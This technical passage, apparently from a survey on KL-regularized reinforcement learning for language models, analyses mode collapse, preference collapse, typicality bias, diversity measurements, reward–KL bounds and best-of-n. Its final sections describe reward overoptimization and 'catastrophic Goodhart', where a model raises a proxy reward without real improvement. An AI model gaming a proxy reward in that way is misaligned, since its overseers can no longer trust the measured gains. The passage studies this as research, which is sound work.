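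Ratios between single texts can exaggerate how concentrated the target distribution is, because they ignore how many texts there are. Suppose the only text with a reward of 1 has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁵ under π0, which is plausible for a specific answer of several hundred tokens, and the texts with a reward of 0.9 have a combined probability of one half. At β = 0.001, the best text is still about 10⁴³ times as likely under the target as a text with a reward of 0.9 and the same probability under π0. But the texts with a reward of 0.9 are together about 10²¹ times as likely as the best text, because their combined probability under π0 outweighs the gap in reward. The same formula holds for a group of outputs that share a reward, with the group's total probability in place of π0(y), and these totals determine where the target distribution puts its probability. The exponential effect therefore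 also occurs with long texts, but it need not favour one text over all the others combined. GX-Chen and colleagues ran their simulations on sets of only 100 options, too few for this problem to arise.

### Tied rewards

When two outputs have the same reward, the term with β drops out, and the ratio of their probabilities under the target is the same as under π0. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Both become more likely by the same factor as wrong answers lose probability. If the reference model produces one correct method a thousand times as often as another, the target does too, at every β.

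A tie for the highest reward also prevents the complete loss of entropy that graded rewards cause. Suppose the river and the thief both have a reward of 1, while the weaver keeps its 0.5 and the candle its 0. As β approaches zero, the target's probabilities approach 4/7 for the river and 3/7 for the thief, with an entropy of 0.683 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two outputs. When the thief had a reward of 0.9, the target approached the river alone, and entropy was down to 0.0004 nats at β = 0.01.

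For a pass-or-fail reward, the entropy of the target splits into three parts. Let p be the probability of a correct output under the target, H_c the entropy among correct outputs and H_w the entropy among wrong ones. Then

H(π_β) = h(p) + p H_c + (1 − p) H_w,

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the pass-or-fail result. Neither H_c nor H_w depends on β, because ratios within each group never change. Only p changes, and as it approaches 1 the entropy approaches H_c.

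The final entropy can be much lower or much higher than the initial entropy. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 100 wrong ones. Its entropy is 3.00 nats, and the target's entropy approaches zero. The lost entropy came entirely from variety among wrong answers and uncertainty about whether the answer would be right. If the reference model instead gives a single wrong answer 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100 correct ones, its entropy is 0.79 nats and the target's approaches 4.61. Entropy over outputs is therefore a poor measure of the diversity users would miss, unless one separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

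Strategies can differ in reward even when the outputs they produce tie. In Liu's model, the same mixture of solution strategies has to serve every prompt, and a strategy's reward is its average success rate. Two strategies that solve 80% and 75% of prompts therefore have different rewards, although each single answer scores 0 or 1. As training continues, the odds of the stronger strategy over the weaker one grow exponentially with the difference of 0.05, and the weaker strategy disappears even if it alone can solve some of the prompts.

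The target for a single prompt favors the better strategy much less. If two strategies are equally likely under π0 and succeed in 80% and 75% of attempts, their probabilities approach about 0.52 and 0.48 as β approaches zero. The target can keep the successful attempts of both strategies and drop the failures, but a model that can only choose between strategies cannot. It is an open question how far real language models share strategies across prompts in this way. Liu makes no claim about any specific model beyond what published performance curves show.

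### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that commonly used settings make the optimum unimodal "by construction", so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a model without diversity. In the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), they write that probability tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. In both versions, they name a low β and equal verifiable rewards as the typical causes.

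Juneja and colleagues use the same exponential formula to argue that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any output with positive probability under π0 also has positive probability under the target. The theorem is correct but guarantees little diversity. In the graded example at β = 0.01, the candle keeps a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so nobody would ever see it, and the effective number of outputs is barely above one.

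GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case when rewards are graded and the gaps between them are many times β. Their pairwise ratios are exact, and real diversity would survive only if many outputs still had nearly equal scores or if much larger groups of slightly worse outputs outweighed the best ones.

The case for calling this "collapse" is weaker when rewards are tied. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, a definition that does not compare the target with the reference model π0. If π0 makes one correct answer a thousand times as likely as another and both earn the same reward, the target keeps that ratio, and both distributions fail the definition. The objective does not make the rare answer more likely relative to the common one, as some may have hoped, but "collapse" suggests a loss of diversity among correct answers,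 and the objective has removed none.

How much this matters depends on how lopsided the reference model is. Skobelev and colleagues compared four instruction-tuned models, before any further fine-tuning, with human answers, using the probability that two independent responses coincide. On three social surveys, three of the models had median coincidence rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human answers. On programming problems, where the measure was structural similarity between programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. A worrying imbalance is thus common in some tasks and absent in others.

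One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments also suggests that the objective is only part of the explanation. They rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2, and in all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. The objective's target distribution keeps the reference model's ratio between the answers, so unless that ratio was already extreme, training removed an answer that the target would have kept.

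## Diversity loss when the reward is learned from human preferences

A reward learned from human comparisons is graded, and it is usually fitted so that the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. We can therefore calculate how a nearly even split of opinion leads to a model that almost always gives the same answer.

### Rewards from pairwise comparisons

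To fit a reward to people's choices between two answers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a reward and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

Dividing by the probability of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(y₁ preferred) / P(y₂ preferred)] = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

An even split thus means that the rewards are equal, a 51–49 split means that they differ by 0.04, and a 90–10 split means that they differ by 2.2. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this procedure recovers the true reward if people really choose as the formula assumes and the data represent their choices exactly.

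Putting the gap into the ratio formula for the target gives

π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] × [P(y₁ preferred)/P(y₂ preferred)]^(1/β).

The penalty coefficient β therefore sets the power to which the target raises the odds of preference. If the reference model π0 makes the two answers equally likely, the more popular one has the following share under the target.

| People who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
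|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the target distribution reproduces the split in people's preferences. At β = 0.01, the model gives the answer preferred by 51% of people 98% of the time, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.69 to 0.09 nats. β = 1 reproduces the split only if the reward is in units of log-odds, so a published β means little without the scale of the reward.

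A small β also amplifies random variation in the preference data. Suppose 100 people compare two equally good answers and each chooses at random. More than a third of the time, the split will be 55 to 45 or wider. A reward fitted to a 55 to 45 split has a gap of 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the target distribution gives the answer with 55 votes a probability of 88%. Real reward models pool comparisons of many different answers, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

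### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues show that a KL penalty generally prevents a trained model from giving each answer as often as people prefer it. At β = 1, the target's odds between two answers are the reference odds multiplied by the preference odds, so they match people's preferences only if π0 makes the two answers equally likely. Suppose π0 gives one answer 90% of the time and 60% of people prefer the other. The target still gives the less popular answer 86% of the time. If 60% of people instead prefer the answer that π0 favours, its share rises to 93%, above both π0's 90% and people's 60%.

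The extreme case, called "preference collapse", occurs when π0 gives one of the answers almost no probability. The target then practically never produces that answer, whatever share of people prefer it. Neither a perfect reward model nor replacing KL with another divergence of the same family prevents this. Lowering β below 1 adds a second distortion by exaggerating the preference odds. A lopsided π0 is a different problem from a small β, because the answer was already rare before reward training began.

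To show that lopsided reference models are common, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt and computed the first one's share of their combined probability. For Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this share was usually close to 0 or 1 under the reference model but more evenly distributed under the reward model. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. If so, the result is weak evidence about opinions, because two texts that express the same opinion in 100 and 150 tokens can easily differ by tens of nats in log probability, and the probability of an opinion is the total over all the texts that express it.

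Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term R(π(y)), chosen so that the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)). At any optimum, the derivative of π(r + R(π)) with respect to each probability must equal the same constant, so the derivative of πR(π) equals −r plus a constant. At the desired optimum r is log π plus a constant. Substituting and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two terms with constants do not affect the optimum, because their averages are the same for every model. The average of −log π is the entropy. The only objective of this kind that matches preferences is therefore expected reward plus entropy with a weight of 1. This is equivalent to using a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference model.

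Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so a uniform distribution over them is a poor reference for a language model. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with a uniform reference, its perplexity (e to the power of the average surprisal per token) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. They therefore kept the entropy term only for responses whose probability under π0 exceeds a threshold and used the KL penalty for the rest. They measured the mismatch with preferences as the KL divergence between how the model and the reward model split probability between two responses. The modified method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

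The entropy they report nevertheless fell in the same comparisons, from 1.05 to 0.79 and from 1.85 to 1.71. These values are presumably averages per token, because they are much too small for whole responses of over a hundred tokens. On Llama-2-7B the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the entropy of whole responses may well have risen. These figures don't show whether the model expressed a wider range of opinions.

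Even a model that matched preferences over texts perfectly would not reproduce the distribution of opinions. If all texts have the same reward, an opinion with ten possible wordings gets ten times the share of an opinion with one. Xiao and colleagues aim for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer, but those are exactly the prompts where this problem arises.

### Typicality bias

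So far the reward has reflected only how good people think an answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators also systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias and trace to findings in cognitive psychology. If text that is familiar to people is also likely under π0, the learned reward has the form

r(y) = u(y) + α log π0(y),

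where u is the quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the target formula gives

π_β(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β).

When several answers are equally good, the target is proportional to π0 raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. With α = β the power is 2, and the probabilities of the four metaphors about time change from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.08 nats. At a power of 5, the river metaphor has a probability of 0.79, and entropy is 0.60 nats.

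With typicality bias, answers of equal quality no longer have equal rewards, so tied rewards no longer protect diversity. The bias also adds α Var(log π0) to the covariance between reward and log π0, so entropy falls unless rarer answers tend to be better by enough to offset this term.

Ideas with a stock phrasing gain the most probability, because the power applies to each text separately. Suppose π0 assigns probability 0.5 to a single sentence comparing time to a river, and 0.05 to each of ten sentences comparing it to a candle. The two ideas are equally likely. After the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to 1, the river comparison has probability 0.91.

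Estimating α requires pairs of answers that are equally good. For such pairs, the log-odds of preference equal α times the difference in log π0, so α is the slope of the log-odds against that difference. Zhang and colleagues found the bias in preference datasets, even among equally correct answers. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more likely answer may also be clearer, in which case part of the measured slope reflects clarity rather than bias.

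Even a weak bias can matter. Suppose two long answers of equal quality differ by 30 nats of log-probability under π0, and 70% of people prefer the more likely one. Then α is only 0.028, but at β = 0.01 this is enough to raise π0 to the power 3.8.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that involves no training. Their prompt asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. They report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting in creative writing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a prompt that only asks for all the answers the model can give. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, this simpler prompt reached a coverage score of 92.4% with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt reached 89.3% and 77.6%. A variant that moved the request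 from the system prompt to the user's message reached 93.8% and 87.2%.

Most of the gain may therefore come from asking for a list, in which each new item can differ from those before it, rather than from having the model state probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt could reduce the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that their labelling model could classify. These results show that the model can still produce the alternatives after training, but not that typicality bias made them rare.

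### Measurements on preference-trained models

Measuring how much diversity reward training removes requires comparing models that differ only in that stage. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind. It compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and with best-of-n, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less diverse, both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts.

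*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also follows models through each step of a controlled pipeline. It distinguishes the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of complete outputs and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

Many later studies compare finished models instead. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each step, calculated as e to the power of the average entropy per token. It compares base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on multiple-choice questions, controlled generation, news and stories. A later account of the work, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reports that alignment sharply concentrates probability near the start of a response. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the aligned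 models had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training and received prompts in a chat format.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks that require unpredictable outputs. Asked for random numbers, aligned models produced 7 too often. The correct distribution is known for random numbers, so this test needs no human baseline. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, aligned models became almost fully predictable in some states, which an opponent can exploit. Models that scored better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. West and Potts compared base models with finished aligned ones, so their results describe the combined effect of all the training in between.

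Jiang and colleagues compared embeddings of model responses to 100 open-ended prompts. When a model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity among its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answered different prompts.

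Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase diversity. Much of the apparent uniformity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style, but a substantial remainder comes from repeated ideas. Jiang and colleagues do not attribute that remainder to any stage of training. They suggest that different developers' models may resemble one another because of shared data or contamination with synthetic text, neither of which involves a reward.

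### The role of supervised fine-tuning and the chat format

The main rival explanation is that models lose much of their diversity before they are trained on a reward. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this explanation on Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

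Two of the three training routes include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the target formula. If π is the target for some reward, then β log [π(y)/π0(y)] equals that reward up to a constant. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. With exact fitting, the result is the same target as before. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

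| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Training on verifiable rewards | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, which teaches the model to reason at length before answering, nearly all of the diversity loss comes from supervised fine-tuning. In the Instruct route, preference training with DPO also removed more than a third of the diversity that was left. DPO may have had little effect on Think models only because they had little diversity left to remove. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of human annotators, because the preference data for Instruct included pairs judged by GPT models.

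Supervised fine-tuning does not have to reduce diversity. Instruct training started from the Think model after its supervised stage, when that model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and further supervised fine-tuning raised this to 62%. The Think data came from only two teacher models, whereas the Instruct data came from more varied sources. Skobelev and colleagues likewise find that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity towards that of its training data. The composition of the data therefore seems to matter more than the method. However, Karouzos and colleagues varied the data and other parts of the recipe together, so they report an association and cannot isolate the effect of the data.

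The KL penalty can preserve only the diversity that remains in π0, and developers often use the model after supervised fine-tuning as π0. If two teachers' habits have already narrowed that model, a strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the narrowed distribution. The objective doesn't account for the diversity of the original base model.

There is less evidence on whether format reduces diversity. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without their usual reasoning text. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 32 on geometry, but diversity hardly recovered on any task, which is evidence against the reasoning format as the cause of the loss. They also cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for the claim that chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, themselves reduce diversity, but their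 experiment does not test this. Any comparison that uses a template only for the aligned models, as the branching-factor study did, may therefore mix the effect of the template with the effect of training.

Some of the lost diversity was also of little value. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of good answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest had come from variety among wrong programs. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) goes further and finds that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs.

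In creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove, the Think model's vocabulary diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge still preferred its stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. Each comparison looked at one story at a time, so it would not detect that the model's stories were nearly the same.

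## How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

The target distribution has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, but calculating that maximum requires knowing the reward of every output. Information theory gives upper limits that can be calculated from the KL divergence and how widely rewards vary under the reference model π0 or, for a pass-or-fail check, how often π0 passes.

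### The square-root law

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π0) is never more than log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. With η = 1/β and μ for the average reward under π0, every model π therefore satisfies

η(E_π[r] − μ) ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(η(r − μ))].

The last term depends only on the rewards of the reference model's own outputs. Statisticians call the reward sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if this term is at most η²σ²/2 for every η. Roughly, this means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ². Dividing by η then gives

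E_π[r] − μ ≤ KL(π‖π0)/η + ησ²/2.

Since this holds for every positive η, we can choose the η that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2KL)/σ. The result is

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖π0)).

One nat of divergence can raise the average reward by at most 1.41σ, and four nats by at most 2.83σ. Doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the divergence.

A normally distributed reward meets the limit exactly. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(ηr) shifts it up by ησ² without changing its variance. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here is η²σ²/2. The gain ησ² therefore equals σ√(2KL), so a tighter limit would require knowing more about the reward than its variance factor.

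For other rewards, the limit may be far above the largest possible gain. Any reward between 0 and 1 has a variance factor of at most 1/4, which limits the gain to √(KL/2). In the example of the four metaphors, the target at β = 0.1 has a divergence of 0.441 nats, so the limit is 0.47. The actual gain is 0.207, and even a model that always wrote about the river would gain only 0.230.

### Why a better algorithm cannot beat the limit

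The derivation does not depend on how π was obtained. Mroueh concludes that the limit is a property of the reward's distribution under the reference model, and that no training algorithm can exceed it. A better algorithm can only get closer to the limit at a given KL divergence.

A different reference model can raise the limit if its reward distribution has a larger σ or fatter tails, meaning that very high rewards are less rare. If the tails are "sub-gamma", a class between the normal and the exponential, Mroueh's limit becomes σ√(2KL) + c KL, where the constant c measures how fat the tails are. For large divergences the second term dominates, so the possible gain grows in proportion to the divergence.

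The KL divergence needed for a given gain in mean reward can depend heavily on the shape of the reward distribution under π0, even when the standard deviation is the same. Suppose rewards under π0 follow an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1. The target's rewards are then also exponential, with a higher mean, and raising the mean by g requires g − log(1 + g) nats. A gain of 10 requires 7.6 nats, compared with 50 if the rewards were normal with the same standard deviation. A reference model that usually produces mediocre outputs but occasionally produces brilliant ones therefore allows a larger gain per nat than one whose outputs are all about equally good.

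Mroueh also derives a limit with the two models swapped in the KL divergence, √(2σ_π² KL(π0‖π)), where σ_π² is the variance factor of the reward under the trained model. Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. If training raises the mean of a normally distributed reward by two standard deviations and halves its spread, the original limit is 2.15σ and the swapped one is 2.10σ, only slightly lower in this example.

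### The cost of a higher pass rate

For a verifiable reward, a sharper bound replaces the square-root law. Let p be the reference model's pass rate and q the trained model's. The divergence splits into three parts:

KL(π‖π0) = d(q‖p) + q KL_correct + (1 − q) KL_wrong,

where d(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL_correct is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over correct outputs, and KL_wrong is the same for wrong outputs. Neither can be negative, so raising the pass rate from p to q requires a KL divergence of at least d(q‖p). This bound is a case of the data-processing inequality. Replacing outputs with a coarser description, here "pass" or "fail", cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

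| Pass rate under π0 | Cost of reaching 0.5 (nats) | Cost of reaching 0.9 (nats) | Cost of reaching 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |

The square-root law would require only 1.28 nats for the move from 0.1 to 0.9. The bound of 1.76 nats is exact because the target distribution leaves the proportions among correct outputs and among wrong outputs unchanged, so the other two parts are zero. If a developer measures 5 nats after such a move, 3.24 of them come from changes in the proportions within the two groups, which did not increase the reward.

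Even if the reference model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, a trained model can solve it every time with a KL divergence of at most 6.91 nats from the reference. For a response of 500 tokens, that is an average of 0.014 nats per token. A large improvement in accuracy can therefore require only a very small average change in the next-token distributions.

The bound also holds for averages over many problems, because d(q‖p) is convex, but it can then be far below the divergence actually needed. A model may pass 10% of the time because it solves each problem in one attempt out of ten, or because it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the others. In the second case, no finite divergence can raise the pass rate.

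Drawing from π0 until an output passes gives a pass rate of 1 at the minimum KL divergence, without training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this "rewind-and-repeat" and show that its divergence is log(1/p). It takes 1/p draws on average. They also show how to estimate the divergence without knowing p. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals log(1/p) on average. For example, a first success on the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1.83 nats.

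### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Best-of-n keeps the best of n draws from π0. Suppose no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from π0 has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The best of n draws has a reward no higher than y's only if all n do, so best-of-n returns y with probability

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

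In the four-metaphor example with n = 4, the probability of selecting the river is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.870. The probability is 0.122 for the thief and 0.008 for the weaver. The candle is selected only if all four draws are candles, which has a probability of 0.0001.

To bound the divergence, think of each draw from π0 as a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, with better outputs assigned to higher parts of the interval. The largest of n such numbers has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Its divergence from the uniform distribution is

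∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The number u determines the output, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between outputs cannot be larger:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π0) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as the exact KL divergence for best-of-n, is only an upper bound. In their example, the model has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

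The formula is accurate when π0 is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is about 0.0005 nats. The formula should therefore work well for long texts, but Beirami and colleagues found it considerably too high for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where one short answer has most of the probability. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore put best-of-n at an unfair disadvantage by overstating how far it had moved from π0.

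With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n sampling that breaks ties at random produces a target distribution, because it changes only the pass rate. With n = 16, the pass rate rises from p = 0.1 to 0.815 at a KL divergence of 1.42 nats, the minimum possible for that pass rate. The resulting distribution equals the target with β ≈ 0.27.

For a reward that follows a standard normal distribution, the formula is exact, and we can compare the gain with the square-root limit.

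| n | KL from π0 (nats) | Square-root limit | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Best-of-16 achieves 92% of the largest possible gain for its divergence. Raising the gain from 1.77 to 3.24 takes about 60 times as many samples.

When the reward is graded, rewind-and-repeat gains less reward than best-of-n for the same divergence, because it accepts any output above its threshold, no matter how far above. With the threshold set to give the same 1.84 nats as best-of-16, it gains 1.52, but it needs only about six draws on average. With an average of 16 draws, it gains 1.97, more than best-of-16, at a divergence of 2.77 nats. Beirami and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between reward and KL, while rewind-and-repeat gives the higher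 reward for a given amount of computation.

### How close best-of-n comes to the target

In the four-metaphor example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.541 nats from π0 and an average reward of 0.984. The target with the same divergence has β ≈ 0.068 and an average reward of 0.985. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a small difference in reward means the two distributions are close. If a model's divergence from π0 is no larger than the target's and its average reward is lower by ε, then its divergence from the target is at most ε/β. This follows from the equation that earlier gave the Pythagorean identity. For best-of-4 the bound is 0.023 nats, which equals its actual divergence from the target because both have the same divergence from π0.

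For a standard normal reward, the match is less close. Best-of-16 falls 0.15 short of the optimum, and its divergence from the target is 0.29 nats.

Yang and colleagues also study outputs of m tokens, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If n is e raised to the KL budget, the divergence between best-of-n and the target, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

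These theorems help explain why best-of-n does so well in practice, but we can conclude little from them about the sample sizes people use. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens would require n to be e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Also, even if the divergence per token goes to zero, the divergence for the whole output can remain large.

For single draws, best-of-n multiplies the density of each output by nFⁿ⁻¹, and the target multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that if rewards never tie, the two agree only if F grows exponentially with the reward until it reaches 1 at some maximum. The reward must then be a constant minus an exponentially distributed quantity.

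This may explain a numerical result that Yang and colleagues call striking. They set the reward to the logarithm of a randomly generated probability and found that, with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the target stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the distribution the theorem requires. If they generated their probabilities from uniform numbers, the close agreement would come from that choice and might not carry over to real reward models.

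### When the reward is only a proxy

A reward model's score is only a proxy for the true reward, which is what people want. The square-root law also applies to the true reward, with its own variance factor, but it only sets an upper limit on the increase. Whether the true reward rises at all depends on the errors in the proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimised against the proxies. The proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the fitted curve for reinforcement learning as

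R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). By the time the divergence is e², or 7.4, times its value at the peak, the whole gain has disappeared. The formula cannot be right very close to π0, because R(d)/d grows without limit as d approaches zero, and the square-root law forbids that for a sub-Gaussian reward.

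With 90,000 comparisons and a language model of 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of *a* for proxies of different sizes, while *b* changed smoothly with size. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, such as DPO, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

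Random error in the proxy is not enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both normal, with variances σ_V² and σ_X². Weighting outputs by exp(η × proxy) raises the mean true reward by ησ_V² and the mean error by ησ_X². The true gain is then a fixed share, σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²), of the proxy gain at every KL divergence, so it keeps rising as the proxy gain does. If the variances are equal, that share is half.

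To obtain a decline, Mroueh assumes that the proxy's overestimate of the true reward grows by at least δ for each nat the model moves away from π0. The limit on the true gain then becomes σ√(2KL) − δKL′, where KL′ is the divergence of the target for the true reward at the same β. If the two divergences are about equal, the limit is highest at σ²/(2δ²) nats. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, it peaks at 8 nats with a gain of 2 and returns to zero at 32 nats. The shape resembles the measured curves, but the decline follows directly from the assumption that the overestimate grows.

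A proxy whose error never exceeds ε is much safer. Mroueh shows that the true gain of best-of-n can then exceed the limit for the proxy gain only by a small term, which is 1.56ε for n = 16 and approaches 2ε for large n. By the same argument, the true gain can fall below the actual proxy gain by at most the same term. But nobody can verify such an ε for outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

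### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Z is then infinite at every β, and the square-root law gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed reward, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0.

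Their construction slightly raises the probability of extremely high rewards. If the probability that the proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t² for t above 1, the average reward is 2, and only one output in 10¹² has a reward above a million. Raising the probability of such outputs to one in 10,000, and reducing all others in proportion, increases the average reward by about 200, because the outputs above a million have an average reward of two million. The KL divergence is only 0.0017 nats, because these outputs are still rare and the divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rises.

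If the extreme rewards are errors, the gain is worthless. If the true reward has light tails, a divergence of 0.0017 nats can change its average by at most 0.06 standard deviations. The model would then be almost exactly as good as the reference model, even though its measured reward had risen from 2 to 202. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

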